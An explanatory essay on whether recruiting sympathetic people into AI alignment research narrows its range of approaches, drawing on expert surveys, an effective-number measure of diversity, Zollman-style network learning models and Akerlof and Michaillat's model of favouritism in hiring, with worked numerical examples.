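# Does recruiting by persuasion narrow the range of approaches in AI alignment research?

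## What the question means and what would have to be true

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It is the technical core of AI safety, a broader effort that Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes as the attempt to prevent harm from AI systems throughout their life cycle through engineering, organisational processes and governance standards. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building as interventions "aimed at growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. In practice, these are courses, fellowships, grants, outreach and career advice.

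Field-builders often recruit by persuading people that advanced AI is dangerous, starting with those who already lean that way. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines the AI safety community's forums, career advising, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argues that community-building and the production of knowledge reinforce each other.

The worry, shared by people close to the field, is that researchers with the same intellectual background make correlated mistakes. Suppose five people check an argument, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing a flaw in it. If their blind spots are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 400. If they all learned the subject from the same few texts and have exactly the same blind spots, the chance stays at 30 percent. Real groups fall somewhere in between. Critics say, for example, that some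 early arguments about AI risk conflated a sudden arrival of human-level AI with a sudden leap from there to superintelligence. Readers who all met the subject through those arguments could easily make the same mistake.

A shared starting point helps a field when its premises are sound, because it saves people from rediscovering what others already know. Chemistry, for example, loses nothing by expecting its students to accept the periodic table. But alignment research has few outside checks on its premises. Navaie looked through ten alignment papers for independent replication, third-party audits or external attempts to break the paper's central claim, and found none. The sample was small and coded by one person, and a true rate as high as 28 percent would still be compatible with it. Even so, a mistake that insiders share can last a long time if outsiders rarely check for it.

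Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar complaint about the whole field, that research "coalesces around a few small clusters, rather than spreading bets widely". (Transformer is a news outlet whose primary funder, Coefficient Giving, also finances many groups in the field.) The article also gives the case for insularity. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said that taking on someone he already knew was "so much easier" than assessing a stranger. People who believe they have only a few years will care a lot about saving that effort.

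### Three links

For recruiting by persuasion to make the field discover less, three separate claims must be true. Recruitment must select people by their beliefs (the selection link), those beliefs must guide which approaches they choose (the approach link), and having fewer approaches must make discovery worse (the discovery link).

Some evidence for the selection link comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The size of the gap is uncertain because only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. The cause is also uncertain, since people may enter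 the field because they already believe the risks are not overstated, or come to believe it after they join. The cause matters because selecting people who already hold a belief also brings in whatever tends to go with it, such as their training, their friends and their taste in problems. Persuasion that worked equally well on everybody would change that one opinion but leave the mix of people as it was.

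Part of the gap may also come from where people draw the field's border. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that definitions of AI safety often restrict it, openly or implicitly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. Under such a definition, an engineer who does the same technical work for other reasons does not count as a member, which largely guarantees that the members agree with one another.

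Shared beliefs could plausibly lead researchers to similar approaches, because an approach is a distinct line of attack on the problem, with its own assumptions, methods and tests of success, and assumptions are beliefs. Safety researchers in Field's survey were more inclined than academics (3.57 against 2.40) to agree that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the survey took to mean AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Someone who expects that has a good reason to study today's models. But two people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about nearly everything a research plan depends on, and mentors, job openings and access to computing power may influence their choice of approach more than their beliefs do. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributing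 the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of a neural network's inner workings) to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. If Hendrycks is right, recruiting more doubters would not by itself spread effort across more approaches, because they would face the same employers and grants.

Variety doesn't help discovery if the added approaches are hopeless, and in a small field it can leave every approach with too few people to make progress. Formal models differ on when variety helps. *The Diversity Gap*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, describes quantitative evidence from psychology and the behavioural sciences that sometimes shows a benefit for knowledge, often shows none, and sometimes shows harm.

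### Kinds of diversity

Diversity of approaches means variety in what people actually spend their working time on. A group can have it without diversity of belief, since ten researchers who agree on everything can still decide to try ten methods. Researchers who disagree about everything may also all end up on the same project because it is the only one with funding. One person can also hold a variety of beliefs. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated communities of "pluralist" agents, which keep rival theories side by side and shift support between them, and compared them with "monist" agents, which fit everything they learn into one model. Recruits who share a worldview but hold it in the pluralist way may be less of a worry than the similarity of their opinions suggests.

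Researchers' disciplinary training is also separate from their views about what matters. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in AI safety and AI ethics, two communities with a history of friction. One interviewee said of them that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". The interviews showed little disagreement about what matters, and the barrier they identified was access to knowledge and people. A recruiter could therefore widen the field's range of methods by hiring psychologists, for example, without hiring any sceptics.

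Calls for more demographic diversity among researchers often rest on the claim that more perspectives make better knowledge. Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, distinguish demographic from epistemic diversity and conclude that the claim is only sometimes true. A fellowship that admits people from thirty countries may still give them all the same reading list.

### Counting approaches

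A plain count of approaches misleads when nearly everyone works on one of them. Ecologists have the same trouble with species, and Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, recommends an effective number: how many equally common species would give the same score on a diversity index. One standard version divides one by the sum of the squared shares. For shares of effort p₁, p₂ and so on,

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

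Three approaches with a third of the effort each give exactly 3. The more lopsided the shares, the closer the figure falls to 1.

In a hypothetical pool of candidates, one fifth are sympathetic, meaning they are inclined to accept the field's account of why AI is dangerous before anyone recruits them. Their tastes in research differ from those of the other candidates.

| Group | Approach A | Approach B | Approach C | Effective number |
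|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic fifth | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Other four fifths | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.9 |
| Whole pool | 38% | 28% | 34% | 3.0 |

For the sympathetic fifth, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so the effective number is 1/0.54, or about 1.9. Recruiting from the whole pool gives about 3.0, so a field that recruits only the sympathetic has over a third less variety. Recruiting half from the sympathetic fifth and half from the whole pool gives about 2.5.

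If sympathy is unrelated to which approach researchers prefer, the sympathetic fifth divides 38/28/34 like everyone else, and the field's effective number stays at 3.0 however strictly it selects. Selection can also widen the range. If the two groups' preferences are swapped, so that the sympathetic divide 30/30/40 and the majority 70/20/10, the whole pool has an effective number of only 2.2, and selecting the sympathetic raises it to 2.9. Strict selection on belief is therefore not evidence of narrowing until someone also shows how belief is related to choice of approach.

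The measure also has limitations. It reflects shares and ignores totals. A field of 100 people spread across the whole pool's interests has 34 on approach C, while a field of 1,000 sympathetic recruits has 100 on it, despite the lower effective number. If persuasion makes a field grow tenfold, even its neglected approaches may gain people. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to popular approaches. If a third approach with 2 percent of the effort is added to two that share the rest equally, the figure rises only from 2.0 to about 2.1, though the third approach could be the one that works. Finally, the result depends on how the work is sorted into approaches. Jost notes that splitting every category into two equal halves doubles the number, so although the field's present spread can be measured, anyone who does so must first defend a list of approaches.

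### Variety within alignment and across AI research

A like-minded alignment field can make AI research as a whole more varied. Suppose 90 of 100 AI researchers follow one approach and the other ten work on alignment. If five of the ten follow the majority's approach and five follow a new one, the effective number of approaches is 2.0 within alignment and about 1.1 across all 100 researchers. If all ten follow the new approach, the effective number falls to 1.0 within alignment but rises to about 1.2 across all 100.

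Something like this may happen with ideas. In *aog's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer aog finds people's views on AGI suspiciously correlated, as if they spread more through social networks than through independent reasoning. But aog adds that new and coherent worldviews often grow out of an "intellectual scene", in which a few thinkers produce ideas and a larger group that agrees with them works out the implications. Someone whose main fear is that nobody will study catastrophic risk should care most about the figure for AI research as a whole. The variety within alignment, which recruiting by persuasion could reduce, matters more to someone who fears that everyone studying the risk will back the same failing idea.

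Evidence about one level does not carry over to another. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them into eight types of risk, including noisy data, adversarial attacks and poor monitoring. They warn that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach it from other angles. Their search, which closed in November 2023, concentrated on peer-reviewed work and left out the online forums where much alignment discussion takes place. They found breadth in the wider safety literature, but alignment research could still be narrow within it.

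### Exploring and exploiting

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes, for organisations in general, the trade-off behind the discovery link. Organisations divide the same people and money between exploiting, which means getting better at what already works, and exploring, which means trying things whose worth nobody yet knows. Exploiting brings returns sooner and more reliably, so groups that learn from experience drift towards it, and they can become so skilled at an inferior method that a better one no longer looks worth trying. A group that only explores spends its resources on many experiments and develops none of them.

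March's model of this bears on recruitment. In the model, reality consists of 30 facts, each with two possible values. Fifty members hold beliefs about them, and the organisation has a "code" of received opinion. Members gradually adopt the code, while the code shifts towards the views of members whose beliefs are more accurate. When members adopted the code quickly, they agreed early on a less accurate one, because only people who differ from the code can improve it. Under this fast socialisation, moderate staff turnover improved the code, although recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. "The gains come from their diversity," March wrote. Under slow socialisation, turnover made the code less accurate.

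Recruits in those simulations held random beliefs. March remarked that turnover would be a much less useful source of exploration if recruits' beliefs were closer to the code. This follows from the model's logic, but he did not simulate it. How far the remark applies to alignment depends on how much a recruiter screens for. A newcomer who agrees with the code that AI is dangerous can still differ from it on the other 29 facts.

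Different kinds of evidence bear on different links. Surveys of researchers, and records of who applies to training programmes and who gets in, are evidence about the selection link. The best test of the approach link would record people's beliefs before recruitment and then track the research they chose. Classifying papers and grants gives indirect evidence. Formal models, laboratory experiments on groups and the histories of other sciences mostly concern the discovery link. Models show exactly why a result follows, but only under their chosen assumptions. Experiments observe real people instead of assuming how they behave, but usually on puzzles far simpler than a research problem. The historical record covers real science, but nobody can rerun it with different recruits.

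## Models of learning from shared results

Much of the formal case for variety in science rests on bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns about an option only when somebody tries it. In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modelled a network of people who face the same bandit problem and see some of one another's results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) applies their framework to scientists.

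The scientists choose between a familiar option and a new one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later re-ran a version in which the familiar option succeeds half the time, and everyone knows this. The new option succeeds with probability 0.501, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 0.501 or 0.499. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new option is better. In every round, each scientist picks the option that looks better, tries it 1,000 times and counts the successes. They then look at their neighbours' counts and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

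Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the belief divided by one minus the belief. A result multiplies the odds by how much likelier that result is if the new option is better than if it is worse. For s successes in n trials of the new option,

new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(2s − n)

With 1,000 trials, 500 successes leave the odds unchanged, 520 raise them by about 17 percent, and 480 lower them by about 15 percent. Trials of the familiar option never change the odds, because its success rate is 0.5 either way.

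If a run of bad luck pushes everyone's belief in the new option below one half, nobody tries it again, so no further evidence arrives and the beliefs never change. Wrongly favouring a new option is eventually corrected, because people who favour it keep testing it and find out that it is worse. The only permanent error in the model is therefore to abandon a new option that is better. Zollman's historical example is the bacterial theory of peptic ulcers, which most researchers abandoned after one influential study in 1954.

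### A short run by hand

Zollman illustrates the trap with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who initially assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better than the old one. C and D therefore test the new treatment, while A and B stay with the old. The new treatment is better, but C and D both get slightly discouraging results that each have probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

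Each such result multiplies a researcher's odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so hearing of both multiplies them by four ninths. D's odds fall from 0.66/0.34 = 1.94 to 0.86, a belief of 0.46. Even the new treatment's strongest supporter now prefers the old one, and the group has permanently lost the better treatment. Two such results in a row have a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so this outcome is not very unlikely.

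If the same four people sit in a ring, in the order A, C, B, D, and each hears only from the two beside them, C and D no longer hear from each other.

| Researcher | Starting belief | After one round, everyone hears everything | After one round, ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

D has seen only one bad result and carries on. Suppose the only other possible result is an encouraging one, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Three encouraging results in a row from D would lift B's belief to 0.59. B would then start testing the new treatment too, and B's results would reach C. D may still have more bad luck and give up, but the chance that D never gives up is at least one in three, whereas the fully connected group had no chance left.

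D's persistence is a disadvantage if the new treatment is in fact worse, because D, working alone, would need five more experiments on average to reach the conclusion that the fully connected group reached at once.

### Full connection against a ring

Zollman simulated three networks, running each one 10,000 times at each size. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In the cycle, as in the ring above, each person sees only two neighbours' results. The wheel is a cycle with one extra person at the hub, whom everybody sees. At every size, the cycle settled on the better option most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order was reversed for speed, with the complete network settling fastest. The finding that a community can do better by sharing less is now called the Zollman effect.

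He then examined every possible network of three to six people. Among the networks of six, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparser networks did better. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks were each missing at most three of their possible links.

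Part of the explanation is that unlucky results reach fewer people in a sparse network. After disappointing results for the new option, about four times as many people switched away from it in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. When only one person was still testing the new option, the highly connected network was nearly three times as likely as the sparse one to have nobody testing it a round later. But good results also reach fewer people in sparse networks, so those networks took longer to agree on the better option.

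In Zollman's model, groups did worse when they shared more in total. Success did not correlate with how unequally the links were distributed, and the complete network, where everyone is equally prominent, did worse than the wheel, where everyone follows one person. The figures therefore don't support blaming the wheel's results on that one person's prominence, though this is a natural worry about a field whose members have read the same few prominent writers.

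### Strongly held beliefs

In Zollman's second version of the model, published in 2010, agents can consider any success rate for either option and hold their beliefs more or less firmly. A belief works like an imagined record of past trials. Someone whose imagined record has three successes and one failure expects a success rate of 0.75, and so does someone with 3,000 successes and 1,000 failures. If both then see 490 successes in 1,000 real trials, the first person's estimate drops to 0.49 and the second person's only to 0.70.

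Firm beliefs protect variety as missing links do, because a run of bad results no longer converts everybody at once. When Zollman gave groups of seven much firmer starting beliefs, the ranking of the networks reversed. The complete network became the most reliable, because its members no longer settled on an answer too early and eventually had plenty of evidence to correct them. The cycle became the least reliable, because its stubborn members saw so little evidence that many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

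Either remedy works alone, but combining them leaves people defending the worse option almost indefinitely. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough to test the alternatives properly and then gives way to agreement on the best. Stubbornness also helps only if the stubborn people disagree with one another. If everyone clings to the familiar option, the group will test nothing else.

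### Where the effect disappears

Zollman thought the ranking of the three networks would hold for any gap between the two success rates. Rosenstock and colleagues checked this by running the model at least 10,000 times at each of many settings, and found the effect in only a small range of them. With 10 agents and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network is less than 2 percentage points when the better option succeeds with probability 0.51, and zero when that probability is 0.525 or higher.

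The reason is that when the better option's success rate is high enough, misleading results are too rare for anyone to need protection from them. At a success rate of 0.501, about 46 percent of batches of 1,000 trials contain fewer than 500 successes and so count against the better option. The figure falls to 25 percent at a success rate of 0.51 and 5 percent at 0.525.

The effect is stronger with smaller batches, because their results are misleading more often, and weaker in larger communities. With 100 agents and the original success rate of 0.501, the complete network found the better option in 99.12 percent of runs, after about 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it in 100 percent of runs but took about 1,977 rounds on average, almost a hundred times as long.

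Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model. But in a related one, where agents sometimes try the option that looks worse, well-connected groups did better than sparse ones if the agents explored often enough. They also object more broadly that hiding results makes least sense where the effect occurs, because good data are already scarce there. More stubborn or exploratory researchers, or stricter standards of evidence, can prevent a premature verdict without hiding any data. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, likewise treat sparse communication as only one of several ways to improve accuracy, along with larger communities and stronger prior beliefs, and warn that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources.

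These criticisms weaken the case for sharing less but largely don't affect the case for variety. Rosenstock and colleagues themselves count the need for transient diversity among the more robust findings of this literature. In his later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that the value of variety depends heavily on how hard the problem is. People will probably solve an easy problem individually, so a community gains little by keeping its members spread across different approaches. Variety helps with hard problems, both in bandit models and in models where people search a large space of possible solutions.

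### Conformity, cliques and bias

The agents in the models so far follow only the evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave agents a wish to match their neighbours as well. Each agent scores an option by its expected success rate plus k × (neighbours who chose it − neighbours who chose the other), where k is the strength of the wish to conform. Suppose a scientist expects success rates of 0.50 for the familiar option and 0.52 for the new one, and three of their four neighbours use the familiar option. The familiar option then scores 0.50 + 2k and the new one 0.52 − 2k. If k is above 0.005, the scientist chooses the familiar option despite believing it is worse.

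In general, conformity made these communities less likely to reach a correct consensus. It also means that people's beliefs no longer determine what they work on, so a field could recruit people with very different views who all end up doing the same work.

Conformity can help in other circumstances. Weatherall and O'Connor discuss an earlier model of Zollman's in which each person receives one private clue at the start and then adopts the majority view among their neighbours. Conforming often improves accuracy in that model because it pools many independent clues. Recruits who all learned the subject from the same reading list bring fewer independent clues.

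Homophily, the tendency to favour people like oneself, can help or harm a group's inquiry. In *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, Fazelpour and Rubin divided agents into two social groups and made links more likely within groups than between them. When they varied only how far agents trusted one another's evidence, these cliquish networks generally did better than random ones, plausibly because results that were misleading by chance took longer to spread from one group to the other. When they added pressure to conform to one's own group, inquiry suffered, especially in the cliquish networks.

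Fazelpour and Rubin's communities contain both groups from the start, and homophily affects only who talks to whom. A clique helps by preserving an unpopular idea that the rest of the community can take up later. If a recruiter admits only one of the two groups, nobody is left to preserve the other group's ideas, so the benefit of cliques does not justify recruiting like-minded people.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already thinks, can have a similar benefit. Gabriel and O'Connor found that groups with moderate bias often learned better than groups with none, because their members were slower to give up on options. With a stronger bias, groups could split permanently into camps that ignored each other's evidence.

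### The costs of slow agreement and lasting division

Nearly every mechanism that preserves alternatives in these models also delays agreement. If each round took a month, the complete network of 100 people would settle in under two years and the cycle in about 165 years. The cycle is an extreme arrangement, and real communities fall between the two, but Zollman also found among networks of six people that a small gain in reliability can require much more time. He says there is no general answer to whether speed or reliability matters more. He favours the sparser community when a correct answer is worth almost any wait, and the well-connected one when speed matters a lot or first guesses are probably close to the truth.

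People in alignment who expect dangerous systems within a few years have reason to prefer speed, but also to fear an early wrong consensus, which they might not have time to reverse. The models can't show which reason is stronger, because that depends on how long the field has and how bad each kind of failure would be.

Someone who keeps testing the option that looks worse gives up the better-looking one, but the whole group learns from the results. Zollman describes this kind of exploration as a public good. People who care mainly about their own success will therefore explore less than the group needs. In alignment, the explorer might be a junior researcher who spends two years on an unpopular approach and has few publications to show for it.

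The other drawback is polarisation, in which the disagreement never ends. Strong confirmation bias produces it, as does conformity in some networks, and stubbornness combined with sparse links comes close. A polarised field still has variety, so it would score well on the effective number of approaches. But it lacks the second part of transient diversity, in which people give up an approach once the evidence is against it.

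Hallgren and colleagues' model of pluralist agents shows how camps can persist even while they talk to each other. The agents weighed the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston against the theory that it takes up oxygen. Eight agents observed only how much gas the reaction absorbed, and eight observed only the change in mass, which is better evidence of which theory is right. When the two groups shared what each theory predicts but not which theory they favoured, the gas observers settled on phlogiston and the mass observers on oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

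In another of their experiments, the evidence changed partway through. Four agents saw the change clearly and twenty saw it only faintly. The twenty accepted the oxygen theory much sooner if the four told them which theory they now favoured. A shared verdict can therefore change the minds of people who have little evidence of their own. That is useful when the verdict is right, but in a bandit problem a mistaken verdict could lead everyone to drop an option just as quickly.

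Hallgren and colleagues did not test this. Their agents don't choose which experiments to run, and both theories stay available throughout, so the trap cannot arise. They also say that their results do not establish that pluralism improves discovery.

### Recruits who start out alike

None of these simulations includes a recruiter, but a recruiter would affect them by changing the agents' starting beliefs. Zollman draws each agent's belief independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With ten agents, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all of them start out favouring the familiar option, in which case nobody ever tries the new one. If a recruiter admitted only people who share a single belief, drawn the same way, that chance would be 1 in 2 for a field of any size.

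Zollman's example of four medical researchers illustrates the same point. Their starting beliefs average 0.4975, and two of them test the new treatment. If all four had started with that average belief, none would ever have tested it.

Sparse communication cannot do much about this. A ring mainly preserves the differences people start with. If everyone starts with the same views, some differences will still appear because people in different parts of the ring see different results, but only if somebody tests the new option.

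A larger field doesn't fully make up for its members having similar opinions. The complete network of 100 agents in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations succeeded so often partly because it began with 100 independent opinions, about half of which favoured the new option. Recruiting enough people to make the field ten times larger would improve its chance of success much less if the newcomers all arrived with their recruiters' opinions.

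Selecting for a shared belief can also help if the belief is correct. If every member of a group starts out 90 percent confident in a new option that really is better, and their experiments are as uninformative as those in Zollman's example, the chance that bad luck ever makes them all abandon it is below 9 percent. A like-minded field therefore does well if its recruiters were right, but it has little means of finding out if they were wrong, so it depends more on their judgement than a varied field does.

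The bandit models concern beliefs about which approach works. Recruiting by persuasion selects for the belief that advanced AI is dangerous, so the models give a reason to worry about such recruiting only if agreement about the danger also brings agreement about methods.

The models give a reason to recruit people with strong convictions into alignment research. If most AI researchers think alignment work is unpromising, a minority who firmly disagree will keep testing it despite early disappointments, much like the stubborn agents in Zollman's 2010 model. Their conviction keeps alignment research going but doesn't lead them to try different approaches within it. If they are all convinced of the same approach, their conviction also makes it harder to change course.

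### Which parts of alignment research are hard in this sense

According to Rosenstock and colleagues, network structure matters when the community is small, each round yields little data and the options have similar success rates. They say they don't know which real communities meet these conditions, and none of the simulations was fitted to alignment research. The conditions probably hold in some parts of the field but not in others.

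Much everyday work on existing AI systems looks easy by this standard. To find out which of two training methods makes a model give fewer false answers, a team can test both on thousands of questions and repeat the test the next day. If one method is clearly better, others can confirm it quickly. Protecting a variety of approaches to such a question would mostly waste time, and researchers gain by sharing all their results immediately.

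It looks hard to tell whether a method will keep working on much more capable systems. Today's models provide only indirect evidence, a single informative experiment may take months, and a few experiments can easily mislead. Even if the field is large, few people may be in a position to test a given approach. Approaches can also look about equally good because there is no common measure, since each tends to have its own test of success. Navaie found no independent replication or outside checks in any of ten alignment papers, which suggests that verdicts on an approach sometimes rest on one team's results. That is the kind of small sample that leads a connected community into the trap.

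Some questions are harder still, because nobody can run trials on systems that haven't been built. In bandit terms, neither option ever produces a result, so people keep the opinions they arrived with, however much they share or however long they wait. For these questions, the choice of recruits could matter more than anything in the simulations, although the models can't be used to work out which recruits would be right.

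Alignment research differs from the models in other ways too. Bandit models supply the options in advance, while alignment researchers can invent new approaches or combine old ones. Work on a familiar approach may teach people something about a new one, which would make the trap easier to escape. Researchers may also choose work based on grants and job openings instead of their own estimate of what works. The field may not need to settle on a single approach, because a developer can use several imperfect safeguards together. Variety would then have a lasting value that a model of choosing between two options leaves out.

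The models also hold success rates fixed, which may be the assumption that fits alignment worst. An approach that fails on one generation of AI systems may succeed on the next, or the reverse. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* models people who learn from one another while conditions change. If everyone takes the action that is currently best, they are slower to discover when another becomes better, and fast communication makes it harder to maintain the variety of actions needed to notice. Where conditions keep changing, a community has reason to keep a few people on an approach even after everyone else has correctly agreed that it is worse.

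## Models of hiring that favours the like-minded

In most of the bandit models, the same people stay in the community and can change their minds as results arrive. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) instead models scientists who never change their minds. A science then changes only because new people enter it and older ones retire, so the result depends entirely on who gets in.

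Two paradigms compete in the model. A paradigm is a framework of theory and method that guides a group's research, so it corresponds roughly to an approach in alignment. One paradigm describes the world better than the other, but nobody knows which. Every senior scientist holds one paradigm and trains students at a rate λ. Students adopt their adviser's paradigm and keep it for life. After training, each student produces some research, and then one senior scientist, chosen at random from all of them, evaluates the student. Students who pass become senior scientists, and the rest leave the field. Senior scientists retire at a rate δ.

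Research under the better paradigm is better on average, but luck and skill matter too, so even a fair evaluator who looks only at quality makes mistakes. A fair evaluator rejects a candidate from the better paradigm with probability α and accepts one from the worse paradigm with probability β. The power of the field, 1 − β, is the probability that a fair evaluator rejects a candidate from the worse paradigm. The model assumes that power is greater than α, so fair evaluation always favours the better paradigm at least slightly.

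Academics also tend to favour their own school of thought in hiring, peer review and grant awards, according to research that Akerlof and Michaillat cite. Their model represents this bias by a number ε between 0 and 1, which is the same for both camps. An evaluator from the better paradigm rejects better candidates with probability (1 − ε)α and accepts worse ones with probability (1 − ε)β. An evaluator from the worse paradigm does so with probabilities (1 + ε)α and (1 + ε)β.

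### The growth equation

Let σ be the share of senior scientists who hold the better paradigm. A candidate meets an evaluator from the better paradigm with probability σ and one from the worse paradigm with probability 1 − σ. Averaging over the two gives

chance that a better candidate fails = α × [1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

chance that a worse candidate passes = β × [1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

Favouritism multiplies both errors by the same factor, which is above 1 when the better paradigm is in the minority and below 1 when it is in the majority.

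Each camp grows at λ times its students' chance of passing, minus δ. Both camps retire at the same rate, so retirement drops out when one compares them. What remains is the gap between the two pass rates,

J(σ) = 1 − (α + β) × [1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

and the better paradigm's share changes at the rate

dσ/dt = λ × σ(1 − σ) × J(σ)

The factor σ(1 − σ) slows the change when nearly everybody is in one camp, but it is never negative. The better paradigm therefore grows when J is positive and shrinks when J is negative.

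Without favouritism, J is 1 − α − β, which is positive by assumption. The better paradigm then always wins eventually, and weak evaluation only delays its win. The economist Milton Friedman expected the same in the social sciences, where decisive experiments are rare.

With favouritism, J is smallest when σ is close to zero, because nearly every evaluator then belongs to the worse camp. If J is positive even there, the better paradigm wins from any starting point. J is negative there if

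1 − β < α + ε/(1 + ε)

which is the condition for low power. A field that meets it has a tipping point at the share where J equals zero:

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β)/((α + β)ε)]

The better paradigm takes over if it starts above this share and dies out if it starts below. As fair evaluation gets closer to a coin toss between the paradigms, this tipping point rises towards one half, however small the favouritism.

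### A worked case

Suppose α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, so a fair evaluator passes 60 percent of better candidates and 50 percent of worse ones, and power is 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side of the low-power condition is 0.4 + 0.1/1.1, or about 0.49. Power is just above that, so the better paradigm always wins. With ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is about 0.57, so the field has low power. The tipping point is then ½ × [1 − 0.1/(0.9 × 0.2)], or about 22 percent.

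The table gives the pass rates of better and worse candidates, in that order.

| Better paradigm's share of evaluators | No favouritism | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% / 50% | 56.8% / 54% | 53.6% / 58% |
| 50% | 60% / 50% | 60% / 50% | 60% / 50% |
| 90% | 60% / 50% | 63.2% / 46% | 66.4% / 42% |

When the better camp has a 10 percent share and ε = 0.2, candidates whose research is worse on average pass more often than better ones, because they meet a friendly evaluator nine times out of ten. This happens even though their camp is no more biased than the other. Slight favouritism is enough to create a tipping point. In this case any ε above 0.11 does so, and an evaluator with a bias of that size would reject about 44 percent of better candidates from the other camp instead of 40, a difference nobody would notice from a few decisions.

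In the bottom row, where the better paradigm already has 90 percent of the evaluators, favouring the like-minded widens the gap between the pass rates from 10 points to more than 24, and the field gets rid of the worse paradigm sooner. Recruiters who are confident that their field has the right approach can therefore use this model to defend like-minded hiring. But the majority would be equally confident in the top row, so their confidence isn't evidence that they are right.

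The takeover is gradual. If every senior scientist puts forward one candidate a year, the better paradigm's share takes about 37 years to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. If each puts forward four a year, as a mentor on a busy fellowship programme might, the same fall takes about nine years. People who expect dangerous AI systems within three years could therefore reasonably worry more about other routes to a wrong consensus, such as a few discouraging results that everyone hears about at once.

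A field can escape if its evaluations improve. When the better paradigm's share is σ, it starts to grow again once power exceeds

α + ε(1 − 2σ)/(1 + ε(1 − 2σ))

In the worked case, power would have to rise from 50 percent to about 54 percent if the share is 10 percent, and to about 56 percent if the share is 1 percent. Akerlof and Michaillat interpret several episodes in the history of science this way, including the spread of Copernican astronomy once telescopes gave astronomers better evidence.

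### Variety disappears either way

In this model, the effective number of approaches ends at 1 whether the field settles on the better paradigm or the worse one, so the final count can't be used to tell which. With no favouritism and 10 percent of the field starting in the better paradigm, the number rises from about 1.2 to 2 as that paradigm catches up, then falls to 1 as the worse one disappears. With favouritism of ε = 0.2, it falls from 1.2 to 1 without rising first.

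Losing an approach is therefore harmful only if it happens before researchers have enough evidence to tell whether the approach is better. Zollman's idea of transient diversity is meant to prevent this. Agreement is also poor evidence that a field has reached the truth, since in the model a field can agree fully on the worse paradigm too.

### Persuasion, sympathy and weak tests

In alignment, persuasion corresponds to inheritance. A newcomer reads the field's introductory texts, works under a mentor and comes to see the problem as the mentor does. Seeking out people who are already sympathetic corresponds to ε, and the lack of good ways to tell whether an approach works corresponds to low power.

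On this reading, persuasion alone does no lasting damage. In the unbiased version of the model, the better paradigm still wins even though students inherit everything from their advisers. A field goes wrong only when recruiters also favour their own side and can't judge quality well. A programme that taught one approach enthusiastically but judged its students fairly would do no lasting damage, as long as somebody else taught the alternative.

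This reading has a weakness, however, because ε measures favouritism between approaches. Recruiters who require applicants to take AI risk seriously, but have no preference about how to reduce it, have an ε of zero for every choice between alignment approaches. This model therefore depends on the approach link, as the bandit models do.

Power is probably lower for recruiters than for the tenure committees in the model. A committee can read ten years of a candidate's research. Someone choosing fellows for a training programme mostly relies on an application form and perhaps an interview. Agreement is much easier to recognise in an interview than the soundness of research the applicant hasn't done yet.

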